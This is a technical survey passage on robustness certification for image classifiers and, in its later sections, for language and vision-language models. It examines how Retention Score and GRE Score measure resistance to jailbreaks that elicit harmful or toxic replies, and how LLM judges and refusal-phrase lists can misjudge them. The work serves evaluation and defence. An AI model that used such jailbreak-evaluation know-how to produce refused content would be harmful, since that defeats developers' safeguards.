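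In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) generate inputs with a probabilistic program, which is a generative model made of written rules with random choices in them, rather than a neural network. Their program comes from Bayesian Program Learning and draws handwritten characters from 50 classes, stroke by stroke. An expert can build knowledge about the characters into the rules, and the researchers argue that this keeps the program's output in meaningful regions, away from images that could belong to two classes.

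For a generated character x, let q(x) be the share of random perturbations in a norm ball that change the classifier's answer. The cumulative robustness function is

R(t) = the share of generated characters with q(x) ≤ t.

At t = 0, this is essentially the share of characters for which no perturbation in the ball can change the answer. A larger t allows some failures, so the curve rises with t. The intended guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the estimated share is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ.

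q(x) can be far too small to measure by drawing perturbations and counting failures, so Li, Zhao and colleagues combine two estimates in an algorithm called ACE. For every character they draw 200 perturbations, record the lead over the best rival class, and assume that this lead follows a normal distribution. If the mean lead is eight standard deviations, the estimated failure share is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. On a smaller group of characters they also run multilevel splitting, which keeps the tenth of the perturbed copies closest to failure, makes variations of those, and repeats. Ten rounds are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. They then use a linear regression on this smaller group to correct the normal estimates for the rest.

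The classifier was DCN4, one of the most accurate networks on the Omniglot characters. The table gives the average R(t) over 30 repetitions, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Characters (with splitting) | Seconds | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | 25 (0) | 7,357 | 96.7% (4.5) | none found | none found |
| Splitting only | 70 (70) | 7,262 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
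| ACE | 100 (20) | 2,173 | 95.2% (2.4) | 86.7% (4.4) | 74.0% (6.7) |
| ACE | 800 (60) | 6,878 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

ACE's results have a smaller standard deviation for the same running time. Li, Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign of accuracy because, they write, all the methods are unbiased. But the regression probably adds some bias, since at t = 10⁻¹⁵ the largest ACE run averages 2.9 points less than splitting alone, which is about three standard errors if the 30 repetitions were independent. The PAC statement also assumes that the evaluator can tell for each character whether q(x) is below t, and ACE only predicts this. Even with perfect predictions, 800 characters would leave a Hoeffding error of 4.8 points at 95% confidence.

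A tiny q(x) is also a much weaker guarantee than resistance to an attacker. Consider a linear classifier of 28 by 28 pixel images whose 784 weights all have the same size, and perturbations that change each pixel by up to r. A random perturbation typically changes the lead by r · √(784/3), or about 16r in units of one weight. To fail for only one random perturbation in 10¹⁵, the classifier needs a lead of about eight times that, or 128r. An attacker who chooses the direction for each pixel can reduce the lead by 784r, and can therefore fool this classifier by changing each pixel by only about r/6.

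The researchers justify the tolerance by noting that defences such as randomized smoothing work when failures are rare within the ball. But the curve describes the original classifier, not the smoothed one that this kind of defence protects.

### Random perturbations and a hundred photographs per class

gRoMA also measures random perturbations, but one class at a time and without a generator. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, define the score of a class as

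the probability that | f(x₁) − f(x₂) | < δ,

where f is the network's confidence in that class, x₁ is a random labelled image of the class, and x₂ is a random point within L-infinity distance ε of it. They set ε to 0.04 and δ, which here stands for a change in confidence, to 0.07. A drop from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as a failure even though the answer stays the same, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 doesn't, even though it could change the answer.

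gRoMA's local check is RoMA (Levy and Katz, 2021), which estimates how often random perturbations cause misclassification. RoMA perturbs an image at random, records the network's confidence in wrong classes, fits a normal distribution to those values, and estimates the chance of misclassification from the distribution's tail. It needs only the network's outputs. gRoMA runs RoMA on 100 images per class, skipping those the network already misclassifies, and averages the results.

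A DenseNet with 797,788 parameters and 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 scored between 99.52% (cats and ships) and 99.91% (airplanes). Each class took under 21 minutes. The airplane images showed only the Airbus A320-200, so that score is little evidence about other aircraft.

Levy and colleagues report that the airplane score is within five percentage points of the true value, with less than a 0.0005% chance of a larger error. They get this from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that the local scores can never exceed. They set these limits at five standard deviations of the observed scores on either side, but a few photographs outside the sample could score much lower. If 6% of the class scored zero, the true average would be about six points lower, and a random sample of 100 images would have a 0.2% chance of missing them all, 400 times the stated risk. The only limits known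 in advance are 0 and 1, and with these Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee for this margin, because its bound on the failure probability is above 100%.

An evaluator can get a sound guarantee for random perturbations without any local check, by drawing a new image each time, perturbing it once at random, and counting failures. If 600 such trials produce no failures, the probability of failure is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* offers formal guarantees for a random input with a random perturbation, from sampling alone or combined with pointwise methods. A generator is useful here because it can keep supplying new images after labelled photographs run out. With 100,000 generated images and two forward passes for each, an evaluator could use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate gRoMA's score for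 the generator's distribution to within 0.43 points.

### The price of a sound check

Proofs against worst-case perturbations take far more computing time. auto_LiRPA took about 0.47 seconds per image on ConvBig, while the PGD attack took 0.019 seconds per image on VGG11, a network nearly six times as large. Checking 989,534 images on ConvBig with auto_LiRPA would take more than five days. The proofs also require the network's weights, so a customer of an online service can't run them. A guarantee based on random perturbations requires only the network's outputs, but it doesn't cover perturbations chosen by an attacker.

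Sampling can still handle larger networks than a proof over every possible input can. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* that earlier methods for such proofs could handle at most several thousand neurons.

Levy and colleagues suggest using gRoMA's results when certifying safety-critical systems, including aircraft. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. For example, an engineer might wrongly read "99.91%" as protection against deliberate attacks.

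*Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies PAC guarantees to a different threat, attackers who tamper with the training data. It certifies how much tampering a training process can withstand before the final model leaves a safe set.

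## Limits on the robustness of any classifier, computed from a generator

A robustness guarantee for one classifier does not show how much more robust another could be. The best image classifiers still fail on many images under attack, and the cause could be how people train them or the images themselves. If a generator describes the images, we can calculate an upper bound on how robust any classifier can be on them.

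Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive an upper limit on the distance from an image to a change in the classifier's answer. They assume the images come from a generator that takes standard Gaussian codes and maps nearby codes to similar images. The limit holds for any classifier, including one that nobody knows how to train. They count any change of answer as a failure, whether or not the original answer was right, so they need no labels. The minimal perturbation can't exceed this distance, so the limit also applies to global robustness.

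### Most latent codes are near a boundary

A classifier divides the latent space into regions, one for each answer. Suppose there are two equally likely answers and the boundary between them is flat. A code's distance from the boundary is then the absolute value of a single standard normal variable, whatever the code's dimension. So 68% of codes are within 1 of the boundary and 95% are within 2. A typical code has length 10 in 100 dimensions and length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, so most codes are very close to the boundary relative to their length.

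No other shape of boundary does better. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proved in the 1970s, states that if a region has probability Φ(a), the points within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t), with equality when the region's boundary is flat. The ceiling follows in five steps:

1. Take one answer, such as "cat", and let p be the share of codes that get it. All the other codes form a region with probability 1 − p.
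2. Widen that region by t in every direction. Its probability is now at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) + t).
3. Subtract the original 1 − p. The rest is the share of codes that get the answer "cat" but lie within t of a code with a different answer.
4. Add up these shares over all the answers.
5. Let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant. Moving a code by t moves the image by at most L · t, so a code within η/L of a different answer produces an image within η of one.

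The share of images whose answer changes within distance η is therefore at least

Σᵢ [ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) + η/L ) − (1 − pᵢ) ].

With ten equally common answers, this is 63% for η = L/2 and 89% for η = L. A classifier that always answers "cat" has no boundary, and the formula gives zero for it.

Fawzi and colleagues consider η = 2L. If no answer covers more than half the images, their simplified formula gives a share above 80%, and the exact formula gives at least 95%. To judge whether 2L is small, they scale the images so that their average norm equals the average length of a code. If L = 1 on that scale, 2L is 20% of a typical image's norm with 100 latent dimensions and 2% with 10,000.

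These figures assume the best possible boundary, and an irregular one can be much worse. If two answers alternate in a 100-dimensional checkerboard pattern with cells of side 1, at least 99.4% of codes are within 0.05 of the other answer, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

### Perturbations on and off the generator's outputs

The argument uses an on-manifold perturbation, which turns an image into a nearby one that the generator can also produce. If an attacker can change pixels freely, the nearest failure may be closer but cannot be farther away. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for some classifiers, it is at least half as far away as the nearest on-manifold failure.

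Any classifier f can be turned into a new one that finds the generator's output nearest to its input and returns f's answer for that output. The two classifiers agree on everything the generator produces. Suppose adding δ to a generated image x changes the new classifier's answer. The output nearest to x + δ is at most ‖δ‖ away from it, because x is an output at that distance. That nearest output is therefore at most 2‖δ‖ from x, and f classifies it differently from x. So an unrestricted perturbation that changes the new classifier's answer must be at least half the size of the smallest perturbation that changes f's answer while staying within the generator's outputs. The construction requires finding the exact nearest output every time the classifier runs, which is hard with a real generator.

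Fawzi and colleagues compared the ceiling with the robustness of trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using a GAN with 100 latent dimensions for each. The table gives the distance within which the classifier's answer changes for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical norm of a latent code (first column) or of an image (the other two).

| | In latent space | On the generator's outputs | Any pixel change |
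|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: ceiling** | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| LeNet | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| **CIFAR-10: ceiling** | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, trained against attacks | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

In latent space, the networks come within a factor of about 2.4 to 6.4 of the ceiling. For free pixel changes on CIFAR-10, the network trained against attacks is 50 times below the ceiling, and the ordinary Wide ResNet is 500 times below it. The trained networks' distances come from an attack, so the true gaps may be larger. The ordinary Wide ResNet is also about 30 times more fragile to free changes than to changes on the generator's outputs. The nearest-output construction would reduce that ratio to at most two, so most of this fragility isn't an unavoidable result of the generator.

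With pixel values from 0 to 1, 10% of a CIFAR-10 image's norm is an L2 distance of about 3, or about 1.4 if Fawzi and colleagues measured norms on the −1 to 1 scale that such GANs commonly use. Either way, the 75% ceiling on robust accuracy applies at a perturbation size well above RobustBench's 0.5. At 0.5, the highest AutoAttack accuracy that Bunzel lists is 87.28%, for a model with 95.51% clean accuracy. The ceiling doesn't explain why that model fails on the other 12.72%.

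### A separate generator for each class

If a single continuous generator produces images of both cats and trucks, some latent codes must produce images in between. The first ceiling on robustness depends on such codes, but real photographs may include few such images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoid this problem by treating a conditional generator as a separate generator for each class. Cats and trucks then need not share a boundary in latent space, and the argument starts from the classifier's mistakes instead.

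Suppose the classifier gets at least a share α of each class wrong. Those codes form an error region, and the isoperimetric inequality limits how many other codes can stay away from it. Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is then at most

1 + δ − Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L ),

where δ is the share of codes around which the generator may be less smooth than L. With 5% errors, ε = L and a negligible δ, the ceiling is 74%.

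A classifier that makes no mistakes has no error region, so this formula puts no limit on its robustness. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes results that depend on a nonzero test error from universal ones, which follow from the geometry of the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues call their ceiling "intrinsic robustness", which suggests a broader limit, but it covers only classifiers that are imperfect, and every one of those with a stated error rate.

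They used one generator for MNIST digits and another, BigGAN, for ten ImageNet classes chosen to match the categories of CIFAR-10. They shrank the BigGAN images to 32 by 32 pixels and called the set ImageNet10. To estimate L for a class, they drew 1,000 latent codes and then 2,000 more within distance 0.5 of each. For each nearby code, they divided the distance between its image and the original code's image by the distance between the two codes, and kept the largest ratio around each of the 1,000 original codes. The estimate is the value that 99.9% of these maxima don't exceed, which makes δ = 0.001.

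The result was 12.4 for tabby cats and 14.5 for jeeps, and the published ceilings correspond to a largest value of about 15. For MNIST, the constant was 27.0 for an unconditional generator and 10.3 for the conditional generator on the digit 4. With a constant of 27.0, the earlier kind of ceiling is above 100% for all perturbations smaller than 3.

Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on generated images and attacked them with PGD on new images from the same generator. The table compares the best result at each L2 perturbation size with the upper limit.

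| | Clean accuracy | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ceiling | 98.5% (assumed) | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| MNIST: best classifier | 98.3% | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10: ceiling | 85% (assumed) | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet10: best classifier | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

On ImageNet10, the gap grows from 15 points to 52. The ceiling hardly moves, and even at size 3 it is only five points below the assumed clean accuracy. The published figures are computed with at least 15% errors in every class, and the ceiling would be higher if the errors could be distributed unevenly. For example, a classifier could have the same average error while getting one class entirely wrong and another half wrong, and its ceiling at size 3 would be 84.3%.

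Robust accuracy has improved since 2020, but not enough to make this kind of ceiling informative. If a CIFAR-10 generator also had a constant of 15, the ceiling for a model with 95.51% clean accuracy would be 95.3% robust accuracy at size 0.5, compared with the 87.28% in Bunzel's list. The constant would have to be about 0.9 to lower the ceiling to 87.28%.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for failures among the generator's own outputs. For each image, they looked for a latent code whose output was close to the original but fooled the classifier. They found far fewer failures than with free pixel changes, and robust accuracy came closer to the ceiling, especially on ImageNet10. They prove that the true limit can't be below a classifier's robust accuracy against such perturbations, provided the classifier makes at least the assumed share of errors. But a search gives only an upper bound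 on that accuracy, so these results don't establish a lower bound on the limit. The search is also difficult, because a poor starting code can leave it stuck far from the image.

### A sampled Lipschitz constant is too small

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling underestimates the constant, as it does in CLEVER. The error can be large when there are many latent dimensions. For example, if a generator stretches one of 120 latent directions by a factor of 50 and the others by 10, the procedure above would typically return about 23 instead of 50, because few random directions point anywhere near the one stretched most.

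An underestimated constant makes the ceiling too low, so the ImageNet10 figures are not proven limits. Correcting them would widen the gap to the trained classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues used gradient ascent to search for the largest change around each code. This should get closer to the maximum than random sampling, but it can still fall short, and they used only 100 codes.

A valid ceiling requires an upper bound on L. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) computes one by enclosing all the values that each layer can take in a zonotope, a shape made by stretching and skewing a box, which limits the slopes of the layer's nonlinear steps. The method then passes zonotopes backwards through the network to enclose every gradient it can have, and uses the largest possible gradient size as the bound. It works on GANs and other generators for MNIST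 and CIFAR-10.

The main bound measures changes to the code in L-infinity and changes to the image in L1, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. It also holds when both distances are L2, but may be very loose, because the L1 size of a change to a CIFAR-10 image can be 55 times its L2 size. Replacing a constant estimated from samples with a proven one would make the upper limit on robustness trustworthy and raise it further.

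### How far the assumptions fit real images

The latent dimension doesn't appear in either formula, but it affects how small L can be. Two random codes with 100 numbers are typically about 14 apart. If the images they produce are typically 20 apart, the generator must stretch some distances by a factor of at least 1.4. With 10,000 numbers, the codes are about 141 apart and the minimum L is 0.14, so the ceiling could be ten times lower. A larger code doesn't guarantee a lower ceiling, because the generator could ignore the extra numbers and produce the same images, which would leave the ceiling unchanged. If real images vary in more ways than the codes allow, the generator leaves out some of that variation, and its ceiling could be above or below the true limit.

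Like latent distances, L depends on how the generator arranges its codes, so two generators that produce the same distribution of images can have different ceilings. Both ceilings are valid for those images, but only the lower one is useful. A high ceiling may just mean that the evaluator picked a generator with badly arranged codes.

Fawzi and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to human vision. If natural images came from a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space, small perturbations would have to change what people see. So anyone who believes that people resist such perturbations must doubt that natural images have this structure. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), supports that doubt by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the input space. *The Role of Input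 Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that when classes are concentrated this way, the assumptions behind many impossibility results fail, and theory alone can't settle whether robustness is possible. Concentration doesn't guarantee robustness, since the classes may still lie too close together.

Generator error weakens the ceiling further. For ten equally common answers and a generator with Lipschitz constant L, Fawzi and colleagues' result limits the mean minimal perturbation on real images to

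0.47 · L + W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, as in the transfer bound. The available estimates of W for CIFAR-10 generators are too large for this ceiling to be of any use. Zhang and colleagues avoid this term by training and testing on generated images, so their comparison is fair but says nothing definite about photographs.

### Reading a score against a ceiling

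Suppose a certificate proves that a model's mean minimal perturbation is at least 1.1, and a valid ceiling for the same images is 1.3. Then no other classifier can beat the model by more than 0.2, and getting more robustness than that requires changing the task, perhaps by using sharper images or fewer classes. If the ceiling is instead 7, which is roughly what 0.47 · L gives for L = 15, we can't tell whether 1.1 is close to the best possible score.

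A tight ceiling could also show that a certificate is false. Some calibrated GREAT Scores are about 1.2, so a valid ceiling below 1.2 on the same images would prove that those scores aren't lower bounds on the mean. With ten equally common answers, the formula gives a ceiling that low only if L is below about 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their large gap that claims that adversarial examples are inevitable don't apply to real image distributions. Their results support only the weaker conclusion that the isoperimetric argument doesn't show adversarial examples to be inevitable on the images they generated. A ceiling of 80% doesn't show that some classifier can reach 80%. When the best classifier reaches 27.8%, the cause could be poor training, a limit that the isoperimetric argument misses, or both.

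Later work tries to lower the limit by using more information about the labels. The isoperimetric argument allows a classifier's errors to form whatever region is hardest to reach. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors of leading classifiers tend to fall on images whose labels are uncertain, and obtained more accurate estimates by considering only error regions with uncertain labels. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) starts from the Bayes error, the share of inputs that even the best possible classifier gets wrong because the classes overlap, and proves that requiring robustness increases the unavoidable error.

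Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated a limit by extrapolation instead. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated CIFAR-10 images, with generators of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that, with a perfect generator and unlimited computation, robust accuracy would level off near 90% for L-infinity perturbations of 8/255. Their best model reached 74%, about the same as the top model on the leaderboard in April 2026. This limit applies to one way of training networks, not to every classifier, but it is close enough to current results to suggest how much they could still improve.

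In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people also score about 90% on images attacked to fool their best model. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. The benchmark still uses the original labels, so a classifier that labelled those images correctly, as people do, would be marked wrong.

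## The same idea applied to language and vision-language models

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, so its answer can be checked against the correct label. A chatbot can reply with any text, so an evaluator has to decide which replies count as failures. Two successors to the GREAT Score, by the same authors, use a second model, called a judge, to make this decision. Like the GREAT Score, they generate inputs, measure a margin on each and take the average. The failures are mostly jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to write harmful text that its developers trained it to refuse.

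### Retention Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, evaluate vision-language models, which take an image and a written prompt and reply in text. The judge gives each reply a toxicity t between 0 and 1, and the local score is

√(π/2) · max{ (1 − t) − t, 0 } = 1.253 · max{ 1 − 2t, 0 }.

A reply with a toxicity of 0.1 scores 1.00, one with 0.3 scores 0.50, and one with 0.5 or more scores zero.

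Retention-I, the image version, uses faces from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. The researchers generated 50 faces for each of four groups (young, old, women and men) and combined them with 50 prompts known to elicit offensive text. They scored the responses with Perspective API, an online service that rates the toxicity of text.

Retention-T, the text version, started from 20 harmful requests. DiffuSeq, a diffusion model for text, paraphrased each one 50 times. Each paraphrase then went through BART, a language model with an encoder that turns text into numbers and a decoder that turns them back into text. The judge, a Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters, rated from 1 to 5 how far each reply complied with the request. The paper gives no rule for converting these ratings into probabilities.

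| Model | Retention-I | Toxic replies under image attack | Retention-T | Success rate of text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58% | 0.342 | 9.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50% | 0.164 | 84.5% |

Both scores rank the three models in the same order as the attacks do. LLaVA is the weakest against image attacks and the strongest against text attacks, and the scores reproduce this reversal, which is a point in their favour. But a random ordering of three models would match the attack ranking one time in six.

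There is somewhat more evidence for the text version, because Li and colleagues also tested the plain language models that the three vision-language models are built on, and published the differences. Across all six models, Retention-T has a rank correlation of 0.94 with resistance to the text attack. Only six of the 720 possible orderings agree at least that well, but the models come in related pairs, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated models would.

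Scores match resistance to attack less consistently across groups of faces. For LLaVA, men's faces have the lowest Retention-I (0.197) but also the lowest rate of toxic replies under attack (52%). The correlation between score and resistance over the four groups is −0.8 for LLaVA, 0.4 for MiniGPT-4 and 1 for InstructBLIP.

The image comparison also has no baseline like clean accuracy. The attack's success rate counts every toxic reply, including those the model would have given to an ordinary face. A model that often writes toxic text would therefore do badly on both measures even if the attack had no effect.

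### Online services and run time

Retention-I needs only a service's replies, so Li and colleagues also applied it to GPT-4V and to Gemini Pro Vision, which let users choose how much harmful content to block. Gemini's average score was 0.247 with blocking off, 1.193 when set to block "few", 1.238 for "some" and 1.245 for "most". GPT-4V scored 1.206. In the paper's text, Li and colleagues place GPT-4V between "some" and "most", but its score is between those for "few" and "some".

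The researchers counted each blocked request as a reply with zero toxicity, which gets the maximum score of 1.253. Switching from no blocking to "few" raised the average score by 0.946. No single reply can gain more than 1.253, so at least 75% of the replies must have improved. If the setting only blocked requests, it blocked at least that share of them. The score therefore mostly reflects how often the filter blocked a request. The paper reports no attacks on these services, so it offers no evidence that the filter works as well on altered images.

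The time saving is much smaller than for image classifiers, because a language model needs a forward pass for every word or word fragment it writes. On four A800 graphics cards, Retention-I took 33 to 106 minutes per model and was 5 to 31 times faster than the image attack. Retention-T took about 25 hours and was only twice as fast as the text attack.

### What the theorem promises

The GREAT Score theorem concerns a mean over generated images. The Retention Score theorem is stronger and concerns one original image and a set of prompts. According to this theorem, if a prompt gets a non-toxic reply with the original image, no change to the image with an L2 norm below Retention-I can make that reply toxic.

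An average can't support a guarantee for every prompt. Suppose that, with every generated image, the replies to nine prompts have a toxicity of 0 and the reply to a tenth has a toxicity of 0.49. Retention-I is then 1.13. The theorem would guarantee that all ten replies stay below 0.5 under any image change smaller than 1.13, although the tenth is already almost at the threshold. The proof is adapted from the one for the GREAT Score and contains the same mistake of applying a result about latent codes to changes in the finished image.

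Text output makes the missing Lipschitz constant an even bigger problem. If a model always picks its most likely next word, then as the image gradually changes, the reply stays the same until it switches to a different one. The toxicity rating can then jump from 0 to 1, and the rating before the switch gives no information about how close the switch was. If the model samples its words at random, the chance of a toxic reply can change smoothly, but a single reply is a poor estimate of that chance.

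The experiments don't test the theorem either. Stable Diffusion generated the faces from descriptions such as "a woman's detailed face", so there was no original image for the certificate to cover. The image attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that allows a change with an L2 norm of about 24, which is about 19 times the highest possible score.

### Distances that nobody can type

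Prompts are made of discrete words, so Li and colleagues get a continuous distance by measuring changes to a prompt's encoding, the numbers that BART's encoder produces for it. Their theorem states that the encoding can move by any L2 distance below Retention-T without the reply becoming harmful.

However, only some codes correspond to a prompt that a user could type. If the nearest other prompt has a code at distance 2, then LLaVA's radius of 0.342 contains only the original prompt, and the guarantee doesn't cover any change a user could make. The paper doesn't report how far apart ordinary prompts are in this space, or how far the attack moved them. The guarantee would also apply only to a chatbot that runs each prompt through BART before reading it. When BART doesn't reproduce a prompt exactly, the chatbot receives different words from those the user typed.

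The units are also as arbitrary as those of an image generator's latent code. If someone scales down the encoder's output and has the decoder reverse the scaling, the replies and the score stay the same, but far more prompts fall within the supposed radius.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate in the L0 norm, which counts changes, would be more useful against attacks on individual words. Such certificates exist for text classifiers. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It adapts randomized smoothing by repeatedly deleting random parts of the text, classifying what remains each time and taking a vote.

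The simplest form of the argument is short. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability p, and an attacker makes r edits. With probability at least pʳ, the random deletions remove every edited word, and what is left is the same as it would have been without the attack. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If the correct class gets a share q of the votes, it keeps its majority as long as

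q − (1 − pʳ) > ½.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.99, this holds for up to six edits anywhere in the text, but the classifier receives only a tenth of the words.

Huang and colleagues report that their method beat an earlier substitution-only method on four of five datasets, both in accuracy and in how many altered texts the certificate covers. But certifying a text classifier is easier than certifying a chatbot's free-form reply. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, certifies language models against small word-level changes such as synonym swaps. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* covers a wider range of jailbreaks for SmoothLLM, a defence that votes over randomly altered copies of a prompt. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that enough random changes always disable an attack. The new guarantee allows for a small chance that the attack still works, estimated from data on known attacks. This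 is more realistic, but an attack unlike those in the data could succeed more often than estimated.

### GRE Score

In *GRE Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2026) evaluate only language models, without images. They use conditional generation to create synthetic text and compute what they call the margin in refusal scores. If they calculate the margin as in the earlier method, it is the judge's score for refusal minus its score for compliance, or zero if the difference is negative. They test eight well-known models on five dimensions covering ethics, safety and possible misuse, with separate datasets for each dimension.

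They report that their ranking is consistent with the attack-based ranking on *TrustLLM*, a benchmark covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. With eight models, two unrelated rankings correlate beyond ±0.74 about one time in twenty, so only a high coefficient would be convincing. GRE Score is 5 to 8 times faster than traditional evaluation.

All eight models did worse on robustness and privacy tasks than in other areas. This could be a real weakness, but refusal margins are hard to compare between subjects. A model should refuse a prompt that asks for someone's home address but answer one that asks how to keep one's own address private. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal margin, so the score should be reported alongside how often the model refuses harmless requests.

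GRE Score also finds that larger models are not always more robust, which agrees with earlier attack results. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models and found that success rates were very similar within a model family but varied widely between families. Training data and methods therefore seem to matter much more than size. The similarity within families also makes rankings easier to reproduce than they look, since a score that only distinguished between families could still agree well with attack results.

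Like its predecessor, GRE Score claims to provide a robustness certificate for text. If it measures distance between an encoder's codes, as Retention-T does, the same objections apply.

### The judge's mistakes

In Retention Score's theorem, the function that must stay above 0.5 combines the model and the judge. Even a correct proof would therefore guarantee only that the judge keeps rating the replies as harmless. The model could still give a harmful reply in a style the judge fails to recognize.

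Judges' errors also make safe models harder to compare. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model that gives harmful replies 2% of the time then has a measured rate of 6.7%, and one that gives them 1% of the time has a measured rate of 5.9%. In both cases, most of the replies the judge flags are harmless. At a true attack success rate of 50%, the same errors largely cancel out, and the measured rate is 47.5%.

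*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model used and the wording of its instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that language models acting as judges do not measure adversarial robustness reliably. Like classifiers with identical answers, two judges that agree on every verdict can produce different scores, because the margin depends on how confident the ratings are.

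For image attacks, Li and colleagues used Perspective API to compute both the score and the attack's success rate, so any error in it affects both columns in the same direction. For text attacks, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", and as a successful attack otherwise. The phrase list provides a partly independent check, but it counts irrelevant or meaningless replies as successes. Some of InstructBLIP's 84.5% could come from such replies.

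### Typical prompts and the worst prompt

An average over generated prompts measures how a model responds to a typical prompt, but an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. GPT-4V's score of 1.206 could mean that up to 3.8% of its replies are toxic. At that rate, 78 random prompts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one toxic reply.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) searches for the most damaging input to each model and finds that common defences have close to 0% robustness. It also derives lower bounds on robustness for defences that randomly alter the prompt. These bounds hold for every attack within a stated limit.

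Generated prompts may also be easier to answer safely than the requests they come from. One of DiffuSeq's published paraphrases reads "How can you hack into a secure person for a program?" A model can hardly give dangerous instructions in reply to that, so garbled paraphrases probably raise Retention-T. Generating more paraphrases doesn't make up for starting with only 20 requests. If those requests were a random sample of harmful requests, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error in the average only to within ±0.38, which is larger than any of the three Retention-T scores.

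Averages could still be good enough for ranking models. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) tested whether measurements that need little compute predict how well 33 open models withstand a combination of six attack methods, using 300 harmful prompts. One of these measurements was how each model replied to the unaltered prompts. The results suggest that such measurements can predict robustness to much stronger attacks.

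That study did not include Retention Score or GRE Score, and nobody outside the original team appears to have published a test of either. Retention Score's code is public, so other researchers could compare the score with the rate of harmful replies to unaltered requests. The 20 requests it used came from a collection of 520, and sending each of those 520 once would take about half as many replies as the 1,000 paraphrases did.
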